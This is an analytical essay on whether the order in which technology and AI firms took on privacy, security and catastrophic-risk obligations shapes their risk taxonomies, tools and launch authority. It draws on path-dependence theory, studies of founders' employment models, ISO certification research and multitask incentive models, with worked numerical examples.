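# How the order in which firms adopt safety obligations shapes their internal safety architecture

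## Which safety obligations firms take on, and when they arrived

A safety obligation is a duty to manage some kind of harm. Most technology firms have several, including duties to protect personal data and keep intruders out of their systems. The few that build the most capable AI models also have duties concerning catastrophic risk, which is the risk of mass death or comparable damage, for instance through AI help with biological weapons. Different lawmakers, customers and standards bodies introduced these duties over roughly 25 years, and firms took them on in different orders. It is an open question whether the order still matters inside a firm that now has all of them.

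In the United States, banks and hospitals came under federal data security rules in the early 2000s. Most other industries first faced security regulation later that decade, through state laws that require a firm to tell people when it loses their data. *A Flexible Approach to Cybersecurity Regulation* (2013), by law professor David Thaw in The Regulatory Review, describes this sequence. Suppose that by 2012 a bank and a retail chain each owe a written security plan and a notice to customers after a breach, but the bank began with the plan and the retailer with the notices. Any difference between their security departments today could come from that order, but it could also arise because banks had more to lose from theft than most retailers.

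AI developers also differ in the order in which they took on safety obligations. One laboratory wrote a policy on catastrophic risk within a few years of its founding, while a social media company may have run a privacy office for a decade before it trained a large model. Their safety systems would show path dependence if they differed because of this order, and not only because of the firms' current obligations. No known study tests for this directly among AI firms, so most of the evidence is indirect.

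### What a safety architecture consists of

A firm's safety architecture is its risk taxonomy, its tools and review procedures, and its division of authority over safety decisions.

A firm's risk taxonomy is the list of harms it recognises and the categories it sorts them into. A payroll software company might keep a register with entries for hacking, accidental disclosure, lost records and outages. A customer's complaint that a new AI feature ranks employees unfairly would fit none of them. Specialists' lists also vary. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The previous year's edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2026 edition omits to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

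A typical tool is the impact-assessment form, which European privacy law requires before a firm handles personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. Staff describe what they plan to do with the data, why they need it, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how they will prevent it. Reviewers focus on the risks the form covers, so a form about whose data a product collects will reveal little about whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen.

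Reporting lines indicate how much authority an officer has. The same European law requires a firm's data protection officer, where it must have one, to report directly to the highest level of management. No such rule covers security chiefs in general, and many of them report to the head of information technology, who also has to meet deadlines and defend a budget.

The three parts can change separately. Adding "biological misuse" to a risk register takes an afternoon, while moving the power to stop a product launch from one executive to another can take a year and cause internal conflict. A new entry in the taxonomy is therefore weak evidence that the other two parts have changed.

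### Where the duties come from

Safety obligations come from statutes and also from regulators' orders, which bind single firms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) found that nearly all the FTC's security cases ended in settlements. In these settlements, the firm agrees to correct the practice and to undergo periodic security assessments, with a certified professional attesting to the results. The FTC's orders against Microsoft in 2002 and Twitter in 2011 rested on the charge that each company had deceived the public by promising a level of security it did not deliver. Through such orders, a firm's public promise can become a legal duty that an outside assessor checks.

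The FTC told Congress in 2005 that its settlements over deceptive security claims generally followed the security rule it had already written for financial firms. A software maker under such an order had a duty close to a bank's, regardless of the order in which firms in its industry usually took on duties, so a firm's industry is only a rough guide to which duty it faced first.

Firms also take on duties through contracts, certification and public promises, without a legislature or an agency imposing them. A shop that accepts payment cards agrees by contract to the card industry's security standard. A firm can hire an auditor to certify it against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, because customers ask for the certificate. A developer can also publish a promise, which is how frontier safety frameworks began. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,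 2025) describes these frameworks as policies that set out the tests and risk mitigation measures a developer intends to carry out as its models become more capable. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year.

Obligations also differ in how much they let the firm decide. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of production at which they intervene. Technology-based rules specify the means, such as installing anti-virus software, while performance-based rules specify the outcome, such as not losing payment card numbers. Management-based rules intervene earlier, at the planning stage. They require a firm to assess its own risks and plan for them, but let it choose the measures.

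Thaw regrouped the categories for information security into management-based rules and directive regulation, which names a specific result or measure. He put the security rules under HIPAA, the US health insurance statute of 1996, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), the finance statute of 1999, in the first group. Both require a firm to write a security plan suited to its own risks and then follow it. His main example of directive regulation is the state breach notification laws. On paper these laws only require disclosure, but in practice they direct firms to use encryption, because they exempt a firm whose lost data was encrypted. A firm that wants to avoid the embarrassment of notifying large numbers of people will therefore encrypt its laptops.

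A firm whose first duty is management-based gains a general routine for finding and ranking risks, which staff could later apply to new dangers, while a directive rule may leave it with only encryption software and a letter template. In the United States, however, banks and hospitals started with management-based rules, and most other firms started with directive ones. A lasting difference between a bank and a retailer could therefore come from the order in which the rules arrived or from the type of rule that came first.

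The new state laws on frontier AI combine management-based regulation with specific requirements. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, whose measures they largely design themselves, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is the usual argument for management-based regulation. The usual weakness of this approach is that firms write thin plans or underfund them unless a specific requirement compels them to do more, as The Regulatory Review article describes for data security.

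### Three ways to meet a new duty

A firm that already has a safety architecture can meet a new obligation by extending its existing system. For example, the privacy team adds six questions about AI to the form it already uses, and the same people review the answers. The firm can instead build a parallel system, as when a developer hires biologists to test its models for weapons knowledge and has their head report separately to the chief executive, while the privacy office carries on as before. The firm can also replace its existing systems, which is the rarest and most expensive option. For example, it retires its separate privacy, security and AI registers and builds one review process for all three, with a single executive in charge.

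Firms mix these three courses. A company might extend its risk register to cover AI, run the tests in parallel, and send both sets of results to its long-standing security committee. Outsiders can most easily see a new document or job title, but either is compatible with all three courses. A better sign is who can refuse a launch, and whether that person could do so before the new duty arrived.

If the first framework persists, we would expect firms to extend their existing systems to new obligations. The first framework is the earliest obligation for which a firm put staff, procedures and tools in place, not simply the earliest law that applied to it. But extension alone is weak evidence of persistence, because extending an old system is also cheap and sensible when it suits the new duty.

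### A timeline

- 2001 to 2005: US security rules for finance and then health take hold, under GLBA and HIPAA.
- July 2003: California's breach notification law takes effect. Forty-six states had one by August 2012, and all fifty do now.
- May 2018: The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, begins to apply.
- January 2023: The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide.
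- September 2023: The AI developer Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. OpenAI follows in December.
- December 2023: ISO/IEC 42001 appears.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies at the AI summit in Seoul promise to publish frontier safety frameworks.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act.
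- January 2026: SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, takes effect. The governor had signed it on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.
- January 2027: New York's RAISE Act takes effect.

As of early December 2026, California's law is in force and New York's is not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10, the date of the governor's announcement (SUNY, *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute*, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists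 as starting in 2027. All of this could still change, because in September Senate negotiators were working on a federal bill that would override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The dates of laws are only a rough guide to when firms acted on them. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and many firms spent the next two years hiring for it. The order of American obligations is also less clear for hospitals than for banks. Most health organisations had until April 2005 to comply with the HIPAA security rule, and by then California's breach law had been in force for almost two years. A Californian hospital that put off its security plan until the deadline may have dealt with breach notices first.

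The duties also carry very unequal penalties. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones, after an amendment cut both figures to a tenth of the original, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's cap is $1 million per violation. The most serious breaches of the GDPR can cost a large firm 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $400 million for a developer with revenue of $10 billion. If such a developer gives its privacy office more staff than its catastrophic-risk team, the size of the fines could explain the difference even if it didn't matter which office came first.

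### The order by type of firm

Older software companies typically took on security obligations first. Microsoft came under an FTC order in 2002, long before the GDPR, and published a framework for frontier AI only in February 2025. In between, such companies became subject to privacy law and obtained the security certifications that business customers demand. By the time they addressed catastrophic risk, they had two decades of review procedures to extend.

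Social media companies worked on privacy and content moderation before they took on AI safety obligations. Facebook, now Meta, accepted an FTC order in 2012 that required a privacy programme, and it spent the following years building systems to police what users post. Its framework for frontier AI dates from February 2025. Staff at such companies had long practice in judging whether content breaks a rule, which is a different skill from estimating what a model could help an attacker do.

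A laboratory founded around AI risk reverses much of this order, but not all of it. Anthropic started in 2021, three years after the GDPR began to apply, so it was subject to privacy law as soon as it handled Europeans' data. It published a policy on catastrophic risk in 2023, before any law required one. The state laws reached such firms only later, partly because the firms had grown. RAISE and SB 53 reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. A young laboratory can work under its own commitments for years before it exceeds that threshold, whereas an established software company already exceeds it when it trains its first frontier model. The two kinds of firm also differ in age, founders and sources of income, which complicates any comparison between them.

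Chinese developers became subject to binding rules on data and content before any on catastrophic risk. China's personal information law took effect in November 2021, followed in August 2023 by its interim measures on generative AI, which hold providers responsible for unlawful content. One Chinese firm, Zhipu AI, was among the sixteen companies that made safety commitments at Seoul. For most other Chinese developers, the first legally binding duty specific to AI concerned the content their models could produce for the public.

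A business that only uses AI, such as a hospital group that buys a model to summarise patient notes, probably adopts the HIPAA security plan as its first framework. The frontier laws mostly don't apply to it. RAISE, for example, does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The business is more likely to be subject to state laws on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, which are the focus of most state AI laws, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Studying such firms can show whether an existing privacy or security system can be extended to cover unfair or unreliable AI, but it shows little about whether early legal duties displace work on catastrophic risk, because these firms have rarely been asked to do that work.

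## Does the first framework persist? Two views

A hospital group that extends its HIPAA security plan to cover AI may be following habit or saving money. Scholars of organisations have debated such cases since the 1960s. Some expect early arrangements to shape an organisation for decades, while others expect regulation, imitation and competition to erode that influence.

### What path dependence means

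*Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* points out that writers have used "path dependence" for anything from the bare idea that the past matters to a lock-in that rules out change. In *Path Dependence*, Scott Page (2006) offered definitions precise enough to check. He treats history as a series of outcomes, with a rule that determines the next outcome from the series so far. The process is path-dependent if swapping two past outcomes can change what comes next. If the next outcome depends on which outcomes occurred but not on their order, Page calls the process "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path". For example, a juror's vote is phat-dependent if it depends only on the number of guilty votes so far, and path-dependent if it also depends on who spoke first.

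People easily confuse the importance of early events with the importance of their order, as the Pólya urn shows. Social scientists have long used this toy model as their main illustration of path dependence. An urn holds one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats. Early draws matter a great deal, since a run of maroon at the start makes maroon likelier from then on, and the urn can settle at any mix of colours. But after three maroon draws and one brown, in any order, the urn holds four maroon balls and two brown, so the chance of drawing maroon next is two in three.

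As with the urn, every duty a firm takes on might affect its safety architecture, yet the architecture might be the same if the duties had arrived in reverse order. Evidence that a privacy law changed a firm is therefore not enough to show that order matters. Researchers would have to compare firms that took on the same duties in different orders.

Page also separates effects on the next outcome from effects on the long run. If the person at the urn adds a ball of the opposite colour after each draw, drawing maroon makes brown more likely on the next draw, but the mix of colours always drifts back towards half and half. A firm's first framework could likewise shape how it handles a new duty in 2026 and have no effect by 2040.

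### A worked example

Suppose a firm takes on two duties, privacy and catastrophic risk, one after the other. A new system for either risk costs 10 and covers that risk fully. Once the firm has one system, it can extend it to the other risk for 4, but this covers only 60% of the other risk. The firm values full coverage of either risk at 12.

When the first duty arrives, the firm has no existing system to stretch, so it builds one that costs 10 and brings in 12, for a net gain of 2. When the second duty arrives, building another system would also net 2. Stretching the first system brings in 7.2 (60% of 12) and costs 4, for a net gain of 3.2, so the firm stretches. It fully covers whichever duty came first, privacy or catastrophic risk, and covers the other at 60%. It spends 14 in either case, so the size of the safety budget doesn't show which duty came first.

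This meets Page's definition of a history-dependent decision rule, in which the decision-maker approves a different set of proposals if the same proposals come in a different order. But the result depends on V, the value of full coverage. Stretching nets 0.6V − 4 and building nets V − 10, so the two are equal when V is 15. Above 15, the firm builds a new system for each duty and order stops mattering. Below 10, it would not build even its first system unless a law forced it to.

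The effect of order can also outlast the conditions that produced it. Suppose the firm stretched its system when V was 12, and V then rises to 20 because its products have become more dangerous. A firm choosing for the first time would now build, netting 10 where stretching nets 8. But this firm already has 60% coverage. A new system would add the missing 40%, worth 8, at a cost of 10, so the firm keeps what it has. It will rebuild only when V passes 25. Between 15 and 25 it is locked in, because a new system would serve it better but costs more than the improvement is worth.

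| Value of full coverage | Net gain from stretching | Net gain from building | A firm choosing now | A firm that has already stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.2 | 2 | stretches | keeps the stretched system |
| 20 | 8 | 10 | builds | keeps the stretched system |
| 30 | 14 | 20 | builds | rebuilds |

The costs can also change. If five years of practice cut the cost of stretching from 4 to 2, the value at which the firm builds afresh rises from 15 to 20. If stretching still costs 4 but a supplier starts selling ready-made systems for 7, that value instead falls from 15 to 7.5, and order then hardly matters.

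Under Page's strictest definition, the order in which a firm acquired its systems must matter, as well as which systems it has. If costs stayed constant over time, the firm's choice about a third duty would depend only on which systems it already had. For order to matter, the effect of one system on another must grow or fade over time, as staff build up routines, contacts and habits of thought around the older one.

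The example assumes a short-sighted firm, as Page's model does. A firm that had anticipated both duties might have designed a single system to meet them.

### The case for persistence

The usual argument for persistence starts from increasing returns, meaning that the more people make a choice, the greater the benefit of making it again. The economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example in 1985, and Brian Arthur developed the theory for competing technologies. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, applied the idea to government, where some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse. Inside a firm, the returns come from practice. The fortieth privacy assessment takes much less time than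 the first, and staff who have done forty would probably rather do another than learn to judge whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen.

Page thinks this account leaves out the main cause. In his example market of five buyers and two types of keyboard, each sale makes that type more valuable to everyone else. If that is the only effect, all five buyers end up owning both types, and the order of sales makes no difference. Order matters when buying one type lowers the value of the other, as happens when money, time, space or attention is limited. So skill at privacy reviews does not by itself keep a firm from setting up a good biology team. Something also has to make the biology team less valuable to the firm, such as a fixed budget or an executive committee with one free hour a week.

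An obsolete machine may stay in use because its owner has already paid for it, but only until it breaks. The EH.net encyclopedia's entry on *Path Dependence* calls this the most trivial form of path dependence. George Stephenson's railway gauge is still in use, although none of the gauge-specific equipment of the early nineteenth century is. The gauge lasted partly because wheels and track have to fit each other, so railways replaced each piece to match the rest. A firm's risk register, forms, training courses and audit reports fit together in a similar way, so the firm can replace all of them over ten years and still have the categories it started with.

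Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch's *Organizational Path Dependence* (2009) describes how an organisation gets into this position. At first managers have a wide choice, and what they pick may depend a good deal on chance or on which regulator contacts them first. The choice then begins to reinforce itself as staff get better at working with it, other departments adjust to it, and people expect it to continue. Alternatives gradually disappear until managers have almost no choice left.

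Imprinting is a separate argument that does not depend on increasing returns. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed in 1965 that organisations tend to keep features of their founding period long after it ends. In *Imprinting* (2013), Marquis and Tilcsik define the process as one in which an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short sensitive period and keeps them when those surroundings later change. Founding is the obvious sensitive period, but they allow for others, which makes the idea harder to test on safety obligations. A serious data breach or an FTC order might start a sensitive period in a firm's fifteenth year, and its third framework could then be the one that lasts.

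The part of a risk taxonomy that persists is often a database field. A privacy team that sorts incidents by type of personal data will set up a drop-down menu, then a dashboard that counts incidents by menu entry, then a quarterly target for the count. An engineer who wants to report that a model gave useful advice on making a toxin has to file it under "other". Recoding eight years of incidents to fit a better list is tedious, so a new entry for toxins tends to go at the bottom of the old list.

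Tools and procedures persist partly because auditors expect the same kind of evidence each year. If an auditor accepted signed impact assessments in 2025, the firm will prepare them again for 2026. A team that would rather run experiments on the model has to persuade the auditor that the results are as good as the assessments, and will probably have to produce both in the meantime.

Authority persists through the people a firm hires. A head of privacy who trained as a lawyer tends to hire lawyers, and after ten years one of them holds the seat on the launch committee. Moving such people aside is disruptive. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) found that when leaders of more than 100 young Silicon Valley firms changed their model of employment between 1991 and 1995, more staff left. The departures seemed concentrated among the most senior employees, and higher turnover hurt the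 firms' later performance. A chief executive who knows this may prefer to leave the launch committee alone and add a biologist as an adviser.

### What founders' plans left behind

*Labor Pains* came out of the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how long a firm's first arrangements last. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) describes the project's first round. The researchers identified 676 Silicon Valley technology firms that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. They approached 250, and 100 agreed to take part. Interviewers asked each founder whether they had started with a model for the organisation in mind, and asked the current chief executive a matching question about the present.

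Roughly two-thirds of the founders could describe some plan for managing people. The researchers sorted the answers by what would keep employees at the firm (love, interesting work or money), how managers would control the work, and what the firm looked for in a recruit. That allows 27 combinations, but 71% of the firms they could fully classify fell into three. A "star" firm hired people for their long-term promise and left them alone. A "commitment" firm wanted to be something like a family. An "engineering" firm hired for specific skills and relied on pressure from colleagues. A rarer type, the "factory" firm, paid for set tasks and supervised them closely.

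The founder's plan predicted some of the firm's later practices. Controlling for size and industry, star firms were more likely than factory firms to grant stock options within their first two years. Commitment firms were more likely than factory firms to run background checks on applicants and to hold regular social events.

The pattern is patchy, though. In the analysis of 69 firms, only nine of the 33 comparisons with factory firms are statistically significant even at the 10% level. Over the firms' whole histories, a larger headcount also sped up the adoption of 18 of the 25 practices that the researchers tracked, whatever the founder had in mind.

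In a later round, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, compared the founder's model with the current chief executive's in 156 firms, sorting the models into five types and a category for those that fitted none. The two matched in 94 firms, or 60%. The researchers then followed 154 firms until June 2001. A change of model tripled the rate of failure, while hiring an outsider as chief executive had no appreciable effect on it.

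Hannan and colleagues also cite an earlier result from the project that bears more closely on imprinting. The founder's model predicted how much administration a firm had at the time of the interviews, and the current chief executive's model did not. This result also addresses the worry that founders adjusted their recollections to fit the present. If they had, the chief executive's account of the present should have been the better predictor.

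The 60% figure overstates persistence. Of the 94 matching firms, 48 were in the leftover category both times, which means only that neither plan fitted a type. Among the 86 firms whose founders had a recognisable model, 46 (53%) kept it. Although this study offers the best support for imprinting, it also shows that firms that changed tended to move towards the bureaucratic model within about a decade. Eight founders had a bureaucratic plan, compared with 26 current chief executives, and 12 of those 26 ran firms that had begun on the engineering model.

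A firm in trouble is more likely to change its plan, which could also explain the failure result. The researchers recorded the change of plan before the failures happened, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. They accept that some unmeasured weakness could still have caused both. Only 28 of the 154 firms failed, so a few unusual cases could shift the estimate considerably. And if changing the plan does cause firms to fail, a sample of survivors will contain too many that kept theirs.

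The first framework in each of these firms was a founder's idea about employment, not a safety obligation. Nobody compared firms that had adopted the same two plans in opposite orders. Founders also did not choose at random. 80% of the medical technology firms began with the star model, compared with 17% of the other firms. Comparisons between AI developers have the same problem.

### The case that order washes out

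DiMaggio and Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in the same field look alike because governments and large customers make the same demands of them all, because managers who are unsure what to do copy whoever seems successful, and because professionals with the same training carry the same methods from job to job. All three pressures apply to AI developers. The state laws on frontier AI impose much the same requirements on every large developer. A firm writing its first safety framework can read everyone else's. Staff who tested for dangerous capabilities at one laboratory bring the method to the next.

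Standards bodies have also made it easier to move between frameworks. NIST, for example, publishes a table that matches its AI Risk Management Framework to ISO/IEC 42001, so a firm that began with one can see which documents it can reuse for the other.

A good mapping has a mixed effect in the worked example. If it raised the coverage of a stretched system from 60% to 80%, the firm would keep stretching until V reached 30 instead of 15. Order would then matter in more cases, but it would matter less in each because the gap between the two duties would shrink from 40 percentage points to 20. A table of matching clauses also does not settle who may stop a launch.

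A firm's habits may not be a product of its history, as Page's example of early cars suggests. A century ago steam, electric and petrol cars all had increasing returns, and electric cars outsold petrol cars at first. Page thinks petrol would still have won almost any rerun of the contest, because most Americans lived in rural areas and petrol could be carried to farms in cans. Similarly, if every AI developer ends up with risk registers and launch committees, the reason could be that large firms need them, regardless of where they began.

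A more general argument comes from a theorem in probability theory that Page calls neglected. Suppose a process has a finite number of states, the rules for moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other. Then the share of time it spends in each state in the long run does not depend on where it started. Anyone who claims that a first framework lasts forever has to say which of these conditions fails. For firms, the condition that any state can be reached from any other is hard to dispute, since a merger, a scandal or a new chief executive can turn almost any safety architecture into almost any other. The condition that the rules never change looks weaker, because every new law changes what firms do next.

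Even if the effects of adoption order eventually disappear, that may also take too long to tell us much about firms today. Suppose that each year one firm in ten reorganised and kept nothing of its first framework. After three years 73% of firms would still have some of it, and after ten years 35%. The oldest frontier safety framework, Anthropic's, is a little over three years old, and the company has rewritten it in that time. Differences between AI developers in 2026 are therefore compatible with the effects of order disappearing completely by 2040.

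The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that early choices often last, but deny that this usually does much harm. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they count a lasting choice as a real inefficiency only when a better arrangement was within reach and people still failed to adopt it. They think such cases are rare, because someone can usually profit by fixing them. The firm that stretched its system at a value of 12 and then saw the value rise to 20 would not qualify. It may regret its earlier choice, but a new system would cost 10 and add only 8, so it is right to keep the one it has.

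This argument applies better to keyboards than to catastrophic risk. An office that buys a bad keyboard bears the loss from slow typing. If a firm stretches its privacy review to cover other risks and the review misses a model's ability to help with a weapon, most of the harm falls on people outside the firm, and no competitor profits by noticing. Suppose the public values full coverage at 30 and the firm values it at 12. The firm will stretch its existing review, which is no mistake from its own point of view. The firm's incentives cause the weak coverage, and the order in which it took on its duties determines which risk is affected.

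### Quality first or environment first

In a few studies, researchers have asked firms about the order in which they obtained two common certificates, ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 for environmental management. Both require a firm to write a policy, keep records and submit to audits. A firm with both can run two separate systems or merge them. In *Management Systems*, Bernardo, Casadesus and colleagues surveyed 362 Spanish organisations on how far they had integrated their resources, documentation and procedures.

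In *Integration of standardized management systems*, the same team (Bernardo, Casadesus and colleagues, 2012) then studied the order of adoption in 435 Spanish organisations that held at least these two certificates. They found six groups that had followed different sequences and reached different levels of integration. Organisations with 50 employees or fewer that had adopted the quality and environmental standards at the same time were more integrated than others in the sample.

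Sequence was therefore associated with integration, but the finding is easy to overinterpret because it compares firms that adopted two standards together with firms that adopted them one after the other. Page's test requires comparing firms that adopted the quality standard first with firms that adopted the environmental standard first. Firms of the second kind are scarce, partly because ISO published its first quality standards in 1987 and its environmental standard only in 1996. Firm size also complicates the result, since in a firm of 40 people the same employee may look after both standards and merge the paperwork simply to save time.

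Adopting both duties together might still help, as the worked example illustrates. Suppose a joint system would cover both risks at 90% for a cost of 13. If the firm faced both duties at once and V were 12, it would net 8.6 from the joint system, against 5.2 from building one system and stretching it. A firm that had already built its first system would not switch, because the joint system would add only 9.6 in benefits before its cost of 13.

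Firms that start with one standard can apparently still come close to a fully merged system. *Is there a common pattern to integrate multiple management systems?* compares three organisations in Greece with three in Spain, where certificates are far more common. Most of the six began with a quality standard, and most reported close to full integration. The two groups differed mainly in their audits, which the Spanish organisations had merged further. Six cases are too few to settle much, but they count against the idea that a first system usually blocks the next one.

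*Examining the link between integrated management systems and firm performance* does separate the two orders, though it measures business performance rather than integration. It found that adopting both standards together had a positive effect on performance, while adopting them in turn had a negative effect whichever came first. The negative effect was stronger for firms that began with the quality standard. This is some evidence that order itself matters. It is also possible that the firms able to adopt two standards at once were better run and would have done better anyway.

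There is less research on the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, which is closer to the duties of AI firms. *The order and level of management standards implementation* included the standard in a survey of Polish organisations with two or more standards, but only 81 of the 885 organisations approached returned valid questionnaires.

ISO has since removed one of the obstacles that firms complained about. Its new and revised management standards now share a layout, the High Level Structure, so the section on leadership or internal audit comes in the same place in each. ISO/IEC 42001 uses this layout, which makes it fairly easy for a firm with a certified security system to add AI management to it. Frontier safety frameworks have no shared layout. They must also specify how capable a model may become before the developer holds it back, and a quality manual has no equivalent to that. Catastrophic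 risk is therefore probably much harder to merge into an older system than environmental management was.

### What to expect of AI developers

By January 2027 the largest American developers will have much the same legal duties on privacy and frontier AI, whether they began as software companies, social networks or safety laboratories. If first frameworks persist, the firms should still differ internally. A company that began with privacy would file model risks under headings from its privacy register and assess them with forms about users and data. Its privacy or legal chief would have the final say over launches. A laboratory that began with catastrophic risk would have elaborate tests for weapons knowledge and would add privacy as an extra page in the test report. Authority over launches would probably be the last thing to change, and firms that forced that change would probably lose senior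 staff.

If the effect of adoption order fades, firms' published frameworks should converge first, then their tests, and eventually their reporting lines. After some years, knowing which obligation a firm adopted first would not help predict its safety architecture once its size, revenue and products were known. Firms would also build separate systems for catastrophic risk when the stakes were high enough, whatever they had built before.

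Comparing two firms with the same duties, similar products and similar revenue would test the two views better than looking for a new catastrophic-risk team at an old company. Such a team would fit either view, because even a firm with deeply set habits builds a new system when coverage is valuable enough. In the comparison, the older firm would have extended its privacy system to cover catastrophic risk when that risk seemed remote, while the newer firm would have made its choice only recently. If the older firm still relies on the extended system while the newer one has built its own, that suggests lock-in. If both have built new systems, the older firm's history no longer matters, at least for this duty.

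Very young firms offer another comparison, because a laboratory that opens in 2026 can take on privacy law, a security certificate and a frontier safety framework within its first year. If the Spanish results carry over, its safety architecture should be more unified than that of a firm that took on the same duties over two decades, at least while the laboratory has 50 employees or fewer.

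## Do early legal duties displace later safety work? Two views

A firm that extends its privacy system to cover catastrophic risk may cover that risk thinly but still spend more on it than before. Crowding out is a more serious charge, because it means that work on an early duty takes money, staff or attention that the later risk would otherwise have had. People who expect this think that attention is scarce and that managers give it to whatever a regulator checks. Others think that ten years of obeying privacy law leave a firm with trained staff, good records and access to the board, which it can use when a new danger appears.

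### Effort follows measurement

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, described a problem that arises when an employer wants several things from one person and can measure only some of them. In their example of a teacher, test scores measure pupils' basic skills fairly well, but nobody can measure curiosity or creative thinking with much confidence. A teacher on a fixed wage will probably teach some of both, since most people like parts of their work. Once the school pays a bonus for test scores, every hour spent on creative thinking costs the teacher the money that an hour of drilling would have earned. The best bonus can therefore be zero, even if the scores measure basic skills perfectly.

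The right bonus for drilling depends on how drilling and creative teaching affect each other. In the simplest case, with accurate scores, it equals B₁ − dB₂, where B₁ is the value to the school of one more unit of drilling, B₂ is the value of one more unit of creative teaching, and d is the amount of creative teaching lost for each extra unit of drilling. Suppose B₁ is 6 and B₂ is 10. If d is 0.5, the bonus should be 1. If d is 0.8, it should be −2, so the school should discourage drilling even though drilling is useful. But if practice at drilling made creative teaching easier, d would be negative. If d were −0.5, the bonus should be 11, well above the value of the drilling.

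Much of the dispute over crowding out is about whether d is positive or negative. If privacy work and catastrophic-risk work compete for the same hours, d is positive and a strong privacy law sets back catastrophic-risk work. If experience with one makes the other easier, d is negative and the same law helps that work.

Safety staff at an AI developer are somewhat like a teacher rewarded for test scores, because only some of their work can be measured. A regulator can count late breach notices and missing impact assessments and fine the firm for them, but nobody can count the epidemics that a biology team prevented. Some security officers say that breach notification laws diverted their spending toward compliance. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. If nobody can measure the task, the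 employer has to weaken the competing rewards, which a board can't easily do when a statute sets the fines.

### How much effort moves

A small model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose a firm divides T units of staff effort between privacy (t₁) and catastrophic risk (t₂) to maximise a₁√t₁ + a₂√t₂. The weights a₁ and a₂ are how much the firm gains from each kind of work, and the square roots mean that each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. At the best split, one more unit adds the same gain on either side, so a₁/(2√t₁) = a₂/(2√t₂), which gives t₁/t₂ = (a₁/a₂)².

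| Situation | Total effort | Privacy | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A law doubles the weight on privacy | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| The same law, and the budget rises by half | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| The same law, and the budget rises to 25 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| A later law also doubles the weight on catastrophic risk | 10 | 5 | 5 |

When the law doubles the weight on privacy, the catastrophic-risk team's effort falls from 5 units to 2, although the firm cares about that risk as much as it did before. Raising the budget to 25 would prevent this displacement and keep the team at 5 units, but that is a large increase. If the firm expanded its staff by only half, the team would have 3 units.

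It also matters why the budget rose. If the board added the 15 units because of the law, the catastrophic-risk team has what it would have had without the law. But if the firm's growth would have raised the budget to 25 units anyway, equal weights would have given the team 12.5, so it has 7.5 fewer units because of the law. AI developers have grown very quickly, so a catastrophic-risk team could be crowded out even if it gets bigger every year.

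In this model, displacement occurs whichever obligation comes first. A new privacy law would draw effort away from a biology team that had existed for years, just as an old privacy law would hold back a new biology team. If both weights eventually double, the firm ends up splitting its effort 5 and 5, whether the earlier split was 8 and 2 or 2 and 8.

Order matters only if the first allocation is hard to reverse. Suppose the firm is at 8 and 2 when the second law arrives, so both weights are now 2. Its present split is worth 8.49, and an even split would be worth 8.94. Privacy lawyers can't quickly retrain as virologists, so moving three units of effort means redundancies, recruitment and disputes over who reports to whom. If this disruption outweighs the gain of about 0.46, or roughly 5% of what the firm's safety work is worth to it, the firm will stay at 8 and 2. A firm that had met the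 same laws in the opposite order would stay at 2 and 8.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how an employer should divide tasks between two people. Each task should belong to one person. The tasks that are easiest to measure should go into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into the other. An AI developer that followed this advice would have a head of catastrophic risk with no privacy deadlines to meet. Privacy work would not compete for that person's attention, but the board would still have to divide one budget between the privacy and catastrophic risk offices.

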